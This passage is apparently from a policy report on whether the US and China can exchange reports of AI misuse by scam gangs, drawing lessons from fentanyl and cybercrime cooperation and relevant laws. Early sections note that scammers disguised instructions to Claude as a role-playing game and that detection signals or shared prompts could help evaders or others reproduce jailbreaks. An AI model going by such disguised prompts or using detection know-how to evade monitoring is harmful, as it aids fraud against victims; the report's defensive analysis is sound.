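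*Prompts and outputs* would let her make the match directly, by searching victims' phones for the same sentences, forged passport or fake trading screen. But the scammers also pasted in their targets' replies to translate them, so the file would contain private messages from innocent people, including some in other countries. The file would also show which requests the model had accepted. In the dating-app case, Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to Claude read like an ordinary role-playing game, with no sign of the deception or the payments. Those instructions would be useful to an investigator, but more useful to another fraudster.

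*Patterns of behaviour* range from harmless to highly sensitive. OpenAI publicly describes the usual sequence of a scam: an approach, an appeal to emotion, and a demand for money, often followed by a request for a screenshot of the transfer. The investigator could teach bank staff to recognise this sequence. For hacking cases, ATT&CK codes would let both sides describe methods without translating long reports, but the codes miss some of what matters. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous operation they had seen used about the same number of techniques as many medium-risk users. It stood out because an AI agent chained the steps together by itself, which has no ATT&CK code.

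The sensitive patterns are the ones that show how a company links accounts to each other. Most of the dating-app studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, which disguise where a user is. According to Anthropic, Chinese AI companies also use proxy services when they copy its models, so a detailed description of how Anthropic caught the studio might help those companies avoid detection.

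Some of the recipients might have similar interests. In February, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government. The investigator in Guangdong may not be involved in such work, but OpenAI could not be sure that a file sent to her would stay with her.

The *intended outcome* matters most while a scam is still running. If the report shows that the gang is about to ask a particular man for a final "release fee", the investigator can call him before he pays. Sharing the intended outcome reveals little about how the misuse was detected, but somebody has to guess what the user wanted. Anthropic's risk score, for example, can be high for an inexperienced user who has produced a dangerous program by accident, because Guru and colleagues designed it to register capability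 even without clear intent. A police officer who received only the score might take that user for a criminal.

If the investigator had suspects' names, or the phone numbers and payment details behind their accounts, she could check border records, freeze bank accounts and look for recruiters in her own province. In the Indonesian case, ChatGPT translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, so Chinese police might well identify somebody senior. But the name on an account may be false, and in Poipet the person typing may have been a captive. If police relied on a list of account holders, trafficked workers could go to prison while their bosses stayed free. The file should at least list the users who showed signs of coercion and those who seemed to be giving the orders.

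### What the law allows

American law is strictest about sharing the conversations themselves. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer communication or data-processing services to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' communications, with some exceptions. A company may disclose them to protect its own rights or property, or in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, which might include workers locked in a compound but would not include stolen savings. Lawyers could argue about whether a chat with an AI model counts as a communication under such an old law, but a cautious company would assume it does.

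The act has a different rule for account records, such as names and internet addresses. It restricts only what a company may give to a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American federal, state or local body. On a plain reading, OpenAI could send a suspect's account records to the police in Guangdong more freely than to the FBI. The politics would make a company reluctant to do this, and its own privacy promises might prevent it. By contrast, the emergency exception for contents allows disclosure to American authorities but not to foreign ones. Chinese police who wanted the conversations would normally need mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state asks another for evidence in a criminal case. American prosecutors would then ask a judge for a warrant.

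The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes it easier to share a report within the United States. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share indicators of cyber threats with each other or with the federal government, provided they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It does not authorise them to share with a foreign government. It probably doesn't cover a romance scam, because the act is about attacks on computer systems and the Poipet victims sent the money themselves. The law first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since let it lapse and revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026, so a company's lawyers have to check whether it is in force when the company shares information.

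A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts commercial deals that would give China bulk sensitive data about Americans. The threshold varies by type of data. For example, it is more than 10,000 people for financial data and more than 100,000 for basic identifiers. The hundreds of targets in the Poipet case fall far below these limits, but a file on the dating apps' 25,000 users might exceed the financial limit if it included their payments. However, the rule applies to sales, licences and contracts, and it exempts the official business of the US government, so it should not cover a free tip about a gang sent by the FBI.

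Chinese law puts the decision in the hands of the state. Three provisions overlap:

- Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.
- Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information.
- Article 4 of the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law forbids anyone in China to give evidence to a foreign country without official consent.

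The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, so sharing even a list of wallet addresses requires approval. A company that ignores Article 36 risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan if the consequences are serious. A Chinese developer would therefore need approval before doing for the FBI what WhatsApp did for OpenAI. It might warn another company directly, since Article 36 mentions only foreign courts and police. But China's other rules on exporting data would still apply, and using such a warning to get around the law would be risky if everybody expected it to reach the FBI.

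These provisions do not prevent the Chinese government from sharing, so they would be a poor excuse for Beijing to send nothing. The authorities can approve a transfer, and Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate when the police need data to investigate a crime. The Ministry of Public Security might even get conversations from a Chinese developer more easily than the FBI would from an American one.

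A report would have to pass from a company to its own government, then to the other government, and only then to the police or company that could use it. This takes time, and some of the contents quickly go out of date. For example, the FBI warns in its December notice that an address used by attackers may later belong to somebody harmless.

### From techniques to names

Some parts of a report are much more sensitive than others, so the two sides would do better to agree on the parts one at a time than to exchange whole files. The grades below are a judgement based on the cases and laws above.

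| Field | Example | Main obstacle | How easily sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General techniques | Victims pay a deposit to unlock a fake reward | Almost none, since companies publish these | Very easily |
| Indicators | Web domains, app names, wallet addresses | They go out of date, and Chinese companies need approval | Easily |
| Selected outputs | A forged legal notice or fake trading screen | Private details need removing, and American law may protect the contents | Fairly easily |
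| Victims in the recipient's country | A phone number and the next payment due | Privacy, and the need for speed | With care |
| Signals that link accounts | Shared payment methods or proxy services | They show how the company detects misuse | With difficulty |
| Full prompts and conversations | The instructions behind a false persona | Legal protection, victims' messages, and the risk of copying | With difficulty |
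| Named suspects | A supervisor's name and bank account | Mistaken identity, coerced workers, and distrust of what the recipient will do | Case by case |

The order of usefulness is almost the reverse. A description of general techniques rarely leads to an arrest, but a correct name might. The fields in the middle, especially indicators and warnings about individual victims, are the best to start with because an officer can act on them without learning much about the sender.

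Governments should be especially careful about sharing prompts, even with governments they trust. If a prompt gets a model to help with a dangerous weapon or a destructive piece of malware, anyone who reads it can try it. Sharing the model's output may be more dangerous still, since the output may be the instructions themselves. Developers need time to fix the weakness in models they run on their own servers, and nobody can fix the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models. Each additional analyst who reads the report might leak it, and the sender can't take it back.

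Anthropic showed similar caution in September, when it described several cases of worrying biological research without naming the countries, the institutions or the techniques involved. A government could do the same, and tell its counterpart what a user was trying to make, how far the user got and which kind of safeguard failed, while keeping the text to itself. It could also send a digital fingerprint of a file, a short code that lets the recipient check whether it already holds an identical copy without revealing what is inside. (The fingerprint changes completely if somebody alters a single character, so it works better for images and programs that criminals reuse than for prompts that they retype.)

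In fraud cases, the police would usually lose little if a report left out the prompts. In another of the Cambodian scams that OpenAI described in February, the users posed as lawyers who recover stolen money, and they mostly asked ChatGPT to translate.

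## What does cooperation on fentanyl show?

The fullest part of the record Chan relies on concerns fentanyl, a synthetic opioid painkiller so strong that a very small amount can kill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl and its chemical relatives, killed 77,695 people in the United States in the year to June 2023 and about 37,400 in 2025. Most people who sell fentanyl are non-state actors, like the members of the invented fraud gang.

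### How the trade works

Until 2019, Chinese sellers mailed finished fentanyl to American dealers. Now they mostly sell precursors, the chemicals used to make it. Criminal groups in Mexico buy the precursors, make fentanyl and smuggle it into the United States. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026) explains that this trade is hard to police because the industry that supplies the traffickers also supplies makers of medicines, plastics and textiles. A trafficker's supplier can therefore look like any other exporter, with a website and a sales team.

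Some suppliers know they are selling to people who make illegal drugs. In *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (Brookings, 2024), Vanda Felbab-Brown describes Spanish-language advertisements that bundle fentanyl precursors with substances for diluting cocaine, and shipments that come with instructions for making fentanyl.

Chinese money launderers connect drug sales in the United States to chemical suppliers in China. In a simplified case, a launderer collects a Mexican gang's cash in the United States, and an associate pays the gang the same amount in Mexico. The launderer then sells the dollars to Chinese customers who want foreign currency and takes their yuan in China, where it can be used to pay the chemical supplier. No bank has to send money across a border. As in the invented fraud case, the police in each country see only part of the crime. American police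 can find the drugs and the buyers, and Chinese police can find the factory and the yuan.

### From the 2019 ban to the 2022 suspension

The two governments have had a formal arrangement for exchanging drug intelligence since 2002. Its biggest early success came on 1 May 2019, when China began to control all fentanyl-related substances as a class. The rule defined them by chemical structure, so a chemist could no longer escape it by slightly changing the molecule. The Congressional Research Service reports that China had been the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017. After the ban, American officials found almost none arriving directly from China. The two countries' police also ran joint investigations that led to convictions in 2019.

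Felbab-Brown argues that Beijing expected lower tariffs and a less hostile relationship in return, received neither, and had lost interest in cooperating by the end of 2021. Beijing also objected that the United States had put the Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science on a trade blacklist in 2020 over alleged abuses against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The listing cut the institute off from most American supplies. Chinese officials said the institute was one of the laboratories they relied on to detect fentanyl.

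In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), a Chinese statement dated 5 August, lists eight responses. Three suspended cooperation on drugs, transnational crime and legal assistance in criminal cases, although the visit had nothing to do with drugs. If the two countries had been exchanging reports on AI fraud at the time, the suspension would probably have stopped those too, along with the formal route for obtaining evidence.

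The two countries still shared a little information during the suspension. Xinhua's *China firmly committed to global drug-control cooperation* (2026) mentions that in June 2023, ten months into the suspension, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) told China's Ministry of Public Security about a case of chemical trafficking. A court in Wuhan eventually jailed a father and son who had arranged the illegal sale of 123 batches of controlled stimulants, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Neither article gives the date Chinese police started work on the tip, and the police may have waited until relations improved.

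### What each side paid to resume

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart cooperation when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The United States took the forensic institute off the blacklist the next day (Ching 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). Matthew Miller, a State Department spokesman, openly explained the decision by calling the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" (South China Morning Post, *Beijing warns companies against selling equipment, precursors for fentanyl*).

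Washington gave up a human rights sanction to get help with drugs. It had also applied pressure earlier in 2023 by charging and sanctioning Chinese chemical companies and formally naming China as a major source of illicit drugs. Some in Congress disliked the concession, and a group of senators including JD Vance asked the Biden administration to restore the sanction.

A joint working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. China promised to control exports of pill presses (machines that traffickers use to make fake medicines) and to help investigate money laundering, which it had previously avoided doing. By March 2025 the Chinese government was claiming more than 100 exchanges of information since the start of 2024. Liu notes that American statements give too little detail to confirm what those exchanges achieved.

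In February 2025, President Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, and he soon doubled it. Xinhua later wrote that American tariffs and sanctions had "severely impacted" cooperation, but they did not end it. In June 2025, with the tariff in force, China announced controls on two more precursors, which meant its controls covered all the fentanyl precursors on the United Nations list.

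The two leaders settled that dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists China's promise to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America alongside promises about soybeans and rare earths. The United States halved the fentanyl tariff. Within two weeks, China required permits for exporting 13 precursors to the United States, Canada and Mexico. It added three more in May 2026, shortly after Trump's visit to Beijing. On 22 September, days before Xi arrived in Washington, the Associated Press' *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (2026) put the number of chemicals at 18.

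This timing suggests that Beijing saves its new controls for summits. It does not show that the tariff alone produced them, since China kept adding chemicals after the US Supreme Court struck the tariff down in February 2026. But *Xi-Trump September Summit* (Gupta, 2026) describes an understanding that the replacement tariffs on Chinese goods would stay at or below 20%, which gave Beijing a reason to maintain the wider truce.

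### What information moved, and what came of it

For most of this period the DEA dealt with the narcotics bureau of the Ministry of Public Security. In January 2026 the FBI and the ministry set up their own counter-narcotics working group. Yuyuan Tantian reported in September that they also had working groups on online fraud, violent crimes against children, and fugitives.

The two countries share roughly two kinds of information. At meetings, officials compare drug trends, new substances and chemical controls. In individual cases, police pass on names, shipment details and other leads. Zhang Yong'an of Shanghai University told Yuyuan Tantian that recent unofficial and semi-official talks had also covered chemicals that no government yet controls, and that American chemists were testing which ones traffickers might turn to next.

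The case of Wei Gong, a chemical company owner from Tianjin, shows how information from one country can lead to an arrest in the other. According to the DEA's *Chinese National Arrested in China* (2026), he allegedly sold at least 10 kilograms of synthetic stimulants to an undercover DEA agent and to a dealer in Georgia, and planned to ship more than 1,000 kilograms through the port of Savannah. American officials passed information to their Chinese counterparts, who arrested him in February 2026 for related offences under Chinese law. American prosecutors have also charged him, but the two countries have no extradition treaty and he remains in custody in China. Sharing evidence of AI misuse could likewise lead to an arrest in the country where the suspect is, without extradition.

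The largest case began in early May 2026, when the United States sent China information about two suspects. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese police linked them to an existing investigation and arrested 21 people in mid-August. The Americans had arrested two alleged buyers, accused of soaking paper in drugs and sending it to prisoners. The DEA's *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China as Homeland Security Task Force Works* (2026) adds that Chinese police seized 475 kilograms of synthetic cannabinoids (drugs that imitate cannabis) and closed four manufacturing sites.

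China has also given information to the United States. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged six Chinese citizens and two Chinese companies over fentanyl precursors, and officials told Fox News that China's Ministry of Public Security had supplied intelligence (*Patel says China to tighten controls on fentanyl chemicals*). In May, joint raids in two Chinese provinces and two American states led to five arrests (Yang 2026, *China, US cut off drug trafficking route*).

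Neither government has published a full count. The September summit statement refers to "dozens" of arrests in both countries, and the three joint cases above that involved arrests led to 29 in total. But few of the publicised successes are mainly about fentanyl. Gong allegedly advertised fentanyl-like drugs but sold stimulants, the August raids concerned cannabinoids, and the Wuhan court convicted the father and son over stimulants. A clearer fentanyl case dates from November 2024. That month, the Ministry of Public Security told the US Justice Department that it had made arrests at Hubei Aoks, a company charged in the United States over precursors, and that the company had been dissolved.

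It is unclear how much the exchange contributed to the fall in American overdose deaths. Liu discusses a 2026 article in *Science* by Vangelov and colleagues, who argue that a shortage of illicit fentanyl began in mid or late 2023 and that Chinese controls on precursors may have contributed to it. She finds this plausible but unproven, since better treatment and wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, probably also reduced deaths. If the shortage began in mid-2023, cooperation was still suspended at the time, which makes it harder to credit shared intelligence.

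### Whose fault, and whose leverage?

American complaints range from weak enforcement to deliberate support. The State Department's 2025 drug report called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque" and said that China had often failed to act against companies selling uncontrolled precursors. In April 2024 a House of Representatives committee on competition with China alleged that Beijing subsidised the trade through tax rebates on exports. The State Department has said it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs illicit drugs to the United States. The committee's allegation and the State Department's statement could both be true, because a government can give exporters a tax rebate without checking what they export or intending to send drugs abroad.

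Felbab-Brown argues that China treats police cooperation as a strategic tool, offering it to countries it wants to please and withdrawing it from those it wants to punish. In Brookings' *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, she calls the 2022 suspension China's "standard script". She also argues that Beijing rarely goes after the leaders of powerful criminal groups unless they threaten its own interests.

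Beijing blames American demand for the fentanyl crisis. When a White House official called the suspension "unacceptable", Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin replied that the United States had lost control of prescription drugs and was shifting the blame, according to Xinhua's *China: US to blame for damaging counternarcotics cooperation* (2022). He said China had controlled fentanyl as a class before any other country, although the drug had never been widely abused there. On this view, the tariffs punished China even though it was already helping the United States as a favour.

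Beijing has a good case that American demand drives the fentanyl trade, but its defense of its own enforcement is weaker. For years it said it could not act against uncontrolled chemicals, even when sellers clearly knew what their customers were making. Felbab-Brown doubts that a state with such extensive police powers had no law it could use. Neither government has much right to complain that the other used the issue as leverage. Beijing suspended police cooperation over Taiwan, and Washington blacklisted a Chinese police laboratory over Xinjiang and then cited fentanyl as a reason for tariffs.

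Some Chinese experts dislike this linkage too. Zha Daojiong of Peking University argues in *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations* that cooperation should stay consistent whatever happens to the wider relationship. He published this on the day the Wall Street Journal reported the proposal to trade lower tariffs for a crackdown.

### What carries over to AI misuse

Both governments say they oppose drug traffickers, but China still suspended the exchange over a dispute about Taiwan. Fentanyl was killing large numbers of Americans but not of Chinese citizens, so China lost little by stopping. Yuyuan Tantian emphasises that many of the joint cases began with an American request.

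AI fraud may affect the two countries more evenly than fentanyl does. If the invented gang robs retirees in both Ohio and Guangdong, a government that stops sharing information also hurts its own citizens. That should make a suspension less attractive, though the Chinese leaders who were angry about Taiwan might have accepted this harm as well. Other kinds of misuse look more like fentanyl. If hackers in China used AI to attack only American hospitals, Washington would again be asking Beijing for a favour.

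In return for China's cooperation on fentanyl, the United States removed a forensic laboratory from a blacklist in 2023 and halved a tariff in 2025. For help with AI misuse, Beijing could press again for looser controls on advanced chips. American politicians who opposed delisting the laboratory would object much more strongly to selling China better chips in return for tips about fraudsters. But Washington could also offer information in return, because American companies hold account records that Chinese police would want. It had less information to offer on fentanyl.

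China's most visible contribution, its lists of controlled chemicals, has no close equivalent for AI. A laboratory can identify a chemical by its structure, and the chemical usually has to pass through a port, where an official can ask for a permit. People can copy an open model without passing through any such checkpoint. A government also cannot define criminal prompts the way China defined fentanyl-related substances, because a scammer's request to translate a friendly message looks the same as a grandson's.

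Lists are also convenient for politicians. Beijing can add three chemicals within days of a summit, and Washington can announce it as a success, even if enforcement is poor. Liu prefers to judge cooperation by denied permits, customs seizures, prosecutions and closed companies. Cooperation on AI misuse would produce no list to announce, only police work that may take months and that neither side wants to publicise early, so leaders might lose interest in it sooner.

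An AI model is more like a chemical that is not on any list, such as a solvent with many ordinary uses, because the crime lies in what somebody does with it. In the August 2026 case, the Ministry of Public Security announced that its officers had seized precursors that Chinese law did not specifically control. Yuyuan Tantian presents this as a sign that China will now pursue such chemicals when they enter the drug trade. If so, Chinese police have become more willing to act on a suspect's purpose, as they would need to do when responding to a report of AI misuse.

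The American account makes this less certain. It mentions only the finished cannabinoids, which China already controls as a class, and those alone could have justified the arrests. A conviction based on the uncontrolled chemicals would be stronger evidence.

### How quickly did the exchange revive?

Supporters of an AI exchange could argue that the suspension did no permanent harm, because officials resumed cooperation quickly once their leaders wanted it. The dates support this argument for meetings and regulations, but much less for criminal cases.

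| Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi agree to resume, November 2023 | Working group meets, January 2024 | About 11 weeks |
| Trump and Xi make the Busan deal, October 2025 | China requires permits for 13 precursors, November 2025 | Under 2 weeks |
| American tip about the August raids' suspects, May 2026 | 21 arrests in China, August 2026 | Just over 3 months |
| Joint investigation of Gong opens, 2024 | Arrest, February 2026 | More than a year |
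| American tip about the Wuhan case, June 2023 | Prison sentences, August 2026 | More than 3 years |

The three months in the 2026 case are encouraging, but Chinese police were already investigating the group when the tip arrived. The other two cases were slow partly because drug investigations are slow everywhere. A drug supplier can be worth pursuing after a long delay, because he often has a company, a factory and regular customers. Gong was allegedly in business from 2020 until his arrest. A tip about online fraud goes out of date much sooner, so one held until the next summit may be useless.

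Interruptions have also been common. Cooperation was suspended for 15 months after August 2022, and by Beijing's account the tariff dispute disrupted it for about nine months in 2025. The two interruptions cover about 24 of the 52 months from August 2022 to December 2026. The second was much milder, since the joint investigation of Gong seems to have continued and China kept adding controls.

The exchange is probably stronger now than it was in 2022. The FBI has joined the DEA in working directly with Chinese police, and officials on both sides can cite arrests. But this happened during a truce that both presidents wanted to keep. Since cooperation resumed, it has not been tested by a crisis over Taiwan like the one that stopped it.

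## What has cooperation against cybercrime and online fraud achieved?

The evidence of an online crime is mostly records, and the ones an investigator needs are often on computers in another country. In June 2000 the United States and China signed an agreement on mutual legal assistance, the formal way to get such records. They have never signed an extradition treaty, so neither country has to hand over a suspect.

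Suppose a prosecutor in Ohio wants a fraud gang's Chinese bank records. She writes a request explaining the facts, the suspected crime and why she needs the records. The US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs checks it and sends it to China's Ministry of Justice, which passes it to whichever police force, prosecutor or court can get the records. The answer comes back by the same route. China can refuse if the conduct is not a crime under Chinese law, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or public order.

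This procedure is slow even between friendly countries. In 2013 a review group set up by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from abroad. A gang can open and empty hundreds of accounts in that time. Courts need formal evidence, but police who only want a lead can ask each other directly. Most of the information in a report of AI misuse would be closer to a lead than to formal evidence.

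### The 2015 cyber agreement

The two governments tried to speed up responses to each other's requests about cybercrime in September 2015, when Xi visited Washington. Relations were bad. China had left a joint working group on cyber issues the year before, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. The Obama administration was also preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets.

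In the agreement, each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies, though the promise did not cover ordinary espionage. To fight crime, each also agreed to answer requests for help promptly, investigate malicious activity coming from its territory, and tell the other what it found. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded.

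The agreement also created a hotline that officials could use when there were problems with a request. The AI incident channel agreed in 2026, by contrast, is for sending warnings.

Ministers met three times before Obama left office. In December 2015 they agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should answer. The following June they planned joint work on business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or a boss to redirect a payment. In December 2016 they promised to focus on hacking and online fraud and to keep a status report on shared cases. An exchange of reports on AI misuse would need much the same rules.

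The hotline opened in 2016, and both governments acknowledged that it was working. Neither is known to have published a case resolved through the hotline, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials used it for much beyond tests and routine queries.

Researchers paid far more attention to the promise about state conduct. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. In June 2016 FireEye, another security company, published a study of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its interests. FireEye had counted 262 network break-ins since early 2013. The monthly number had fallen steeply, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that Xi's military reforms, public exposure and American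 legal action had all contributed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

We can learn little from these findings about the fight against crime. Whether a government steals trade secrets doesn't determine whether it arrests fraudsters or answers requests from foreign police. The crime-fighting part never had a comparable public test.

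An episode from the first ministerial meeting shows how the two parts could interfere with each other. American officials suspected the Chinese government of stealing the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. Xinhua reported in December 2015 that the theft was a criminal case and not a state-sponsored attack. That may have been true, but the Chinese authorities published no names or evidence. A government suspected of hacking can use a channel for cooperation on crime to pass off its own operation as the work of criminals.

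The Trump administration replaced the ministerial meetings with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity. The dialogue met in October 2017, when both sides promised to keep using the hotline, and then lapsed as the trade dispute grew. It is unclear whether the dispute over trade or the one over state hacking ended it. But because cooperation on crime was tied to a promise about state hacking, it was always likely to suffer when one side accused the other of breaking that promise.

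### The Dubai operation

Cooperation on fraud has produced more visible results. In April 2026 police in Dubai raided at least nine scam centres in an operation with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security. Xinhua's *China, US, UAE police launch first joint crackdown on cross-border telecom fraud* (2026) describes it as the three countries' first joint police operation. The centres ran "pig butchering" scams, in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online, sometimes for weeks, and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment.

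The fullest account is the American one, *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026), from the IRS, the US tax agency, which also investigates financial crime. FBI agents in San Diego opened their investigation in 2025. They found victims through complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre, interviewed them, and followed their money through cryptocurrency records. The agents identified three scam "companies", called Ko Thet, Sanduo and Giant, and millions of dollars in losses.

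Prosecutors in San Diego charged six people with fraud, and some of them also with money laundering. Dubai Police arrested three of the six, Thai police arrested a fourth, and two remained at large. The other 272 people arrested do not appear in the San Diego charges.

The official accounts credit the participants with very different amounts of work.

| Participant | Contribution described in official accounts |
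|---|---|
| Dubai Police | Led the operation, ran a parallel investigation, made 275 arrests |
| FBI and US prosecutors | Found victims, traced cryptocurrency, charged six people |
| Royal Thai Police | Arrested one of the six in Thailand |
| Meta, owner of Facebook and Instagram | Supplied "critical information", of an unspecified kind |
| China's Ministry of Public Security | Took part as a partner, with no specific contribution described |

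The public accounts don't describe any name, file or wallet address passing directly between Beijing and Washington. The ministry may still have supplied a great deal, because police often don't disclose where a lead came from and China has more experience with this type of gang than any other country.

The Dubai Police statement, published by Gulf Today (2026), instead says that Dubai directed the operation "while enabling real-time intelligence sharing across borders". The FBI's comment in that statement thanks the United Arab Emirates, and Dubai Police in particular, but does not mention China. Much of the information therefore probably went through Dubai. However, *US and China in 'unprecedented' cooperation against scam centres in Dubai* (Zhou) reports that the FBI director, Kash Patel, called the cooperation between the three agencies "unprecedented", so some direct contact is also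 possible.

Working through a host like Dubai helps because the host can make the arrests and combine both partners' leads without either seeing everything the other has. This case was also unusually easy. Most of the suspects came from Southeast Asia, so Beijing did not have to accept the prosecution of many of its own citizens. The raids took place shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, and the Chinese ministry publicised them just after it, when both governments wanted good news to announce.

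### Fugitives and a meeting in Beijing

Patel met the Chinese minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, in Beijing on 24 July 2026. Wang called for more practical cooperation against crime, and Patel welcomed joint efforts on scam centres, violent crimes against children and fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026). The published summaries do not mention AI.

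Each country had just handed over a fugitive to the other. On 23 July Chinese police gave American officers a man wanted since 2004 over the fatal shooting of his wife and the sexual assault of a minor. People's Daily Online's *China repatriates U.S. fugitive wanted for serious violent crimes* (2026) reports that Chinese police had found and arrested him at the United States' request. Three days earlier the United States had returned a Chinese fugitive surnamed Liu, who was suspected in the kidnapping and murder of a Chinese citizen in the Philippines.

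The Liu case is better evidence of direct information sharing than Dubai. Xinhua's *Key suspect in overseas kidnapping, murder of Chinese national repatriated from U.S* (2026) reports that Chinese police several times gave American agencies evidence, which the Americans used to arrest Liu in October 2024, four months after the kidnapping. Sending Liu back took another 21 months. Without an extradition treaty, countries can share information much faster than they can return suspects, which is encouraging for an exchange that would consist mostly of information.

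The two countries can easily agree that murder is a crime, though, and nobody had to explain how a company had detected it. The ministry itself seems to think that the handling of leads could be better. The ministry promised to improve its mechanisms for sharing leads with the United States and other countries in a summary of the year's joint work, Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026).

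The two countries also took part in First Light, a much larger anti-fraud operation that ran from January to April 2026. The international police organisation INTERPOL coordinated it, and China's Ministry of Public Security paid for it. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) lists 97 participating countries and territories, more than 31,000 blocked bank accounts and over 142,000 victims. These totals combine the work of many police forces, and they don't show what information, if any, American and Chinese officers shared with each other.

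First Light does show that police can move quickly when they have agreed on a procedure in advance. INTERPOL runs a system for stopping suspicious payments, and Singapore and Oman used it to block a $6.6 million transfer after criminals impersonated a company's supplier. They needed only the payment details and someone at the other end with the power to freeze the payment, and did not have to complete a full investigation first.

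### Madagascar

The next case involving both countries went less well. Some scam gangs had moved to Madagascar because of pressure in Southeast Asia, and local police raided 13 compounds there. In *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced on 9 September that an American team had gone to Madagascar to help.

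A case in Madagascar at first looked similar to the one in Dubai. A Malagasy justice official told Radio France Internationale that American victims had led the United States to investigate jointly with the Malagasy and Chinese authorities, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). The official said that 160 Chinese citizens had been arrested and would serve their sentences in China, under an arrangement with INTERPOL and the Chinese embassy. The first 50 left in early September.

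Xinhua's *China, Madagascar launch first joint operation against telecom fraud* (2026) describes an operation by Chinese and Malagasy police and mentions no American involvement. The Chinese team had come at Madagascar's invitation.

By late October, American prosecutors were openly complaining that their investigators had been "stymied". The Americans had gained access to more than 3,000 devices from the compounds and matched what they found to complaints from victims at home. But *US indicts Malaysian national after Madagascar scam operation uncovered* (Greig, 2026) reports that Madagascar had sent many suspects to China before the FBI could interview them. According to the court papers, local police had arrested about 400 people, including 40 Chinese leaders, and the FBI was not allowed to question the leaders before they were sent to China or released.

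The United States addressed its complaint to Madagascar, which decided where the prisoners went. Chinese police may simply have asked for their own citizens, as many countries would. But the outcome was poor for both investigations, because the FBI had the contents of the phones and the Chinese police had many of the people who might explain them. If the two forces had agreed beforehand to share interview records and copies of the devices, it would have mattered less who got the prisoners.

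The United States also seeks Chinese suspects from third countries. Either country can do this without asking the other, if it gets to the suspect first. In October the United States secured the extradition from the Netherlands of Zheng Zhao, a Chinese citizen accused of a role in cryptocurrency scams run from Cambodia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026).

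### Who should try Chen Zhi?

The contest over Chen Zhi involved far more money. Chen headed the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that the United States says ran large scam compounds. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged him and the government seized about $15 billion in bitcoin, the largest forfeiture action in American history. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China.

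Cambodia has an extradition treaty with China but not with the United States, so the choice had some legal basis. China also had its own case. Xinhua's *Key member of telecom fraud syndicate repatriated to China from Cambodia* (2026) reports the ministry's allegations that Chen's associates had run gambling websites aimed at Chinese citizens since 2016 and fraud compounds since 2020. In July, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Chen faced a further charge that could lead to the death penalty.

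Neither government has announced any exchange of evidence, though American prosecutors would like to question Chen, who is in Chinese custody, and Chinese investigators would presumably like the records that led the United States to the bitcoin it seized. Both sides have reasons for caution. The American case includes allegations that the Prince Group bribed Chinese officials, and in November 2025 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre suggested that the United States had obtained the bitcoin by hacking years before it announced the seizure.

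A Chinese court could still punish Chen severely, but American victims have reason to worry that the trial may not cover what happened to them.

### Does Beijing protect only Chinese victims?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, argues that Beijing acts selectively against scam centres. Its report *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (March 2026) says that China pursues gangs that defraud Chinese citizens but often ignores those that defraud foreigners. According to the report, these crackdowns led criminals to target Americans because that was safer.

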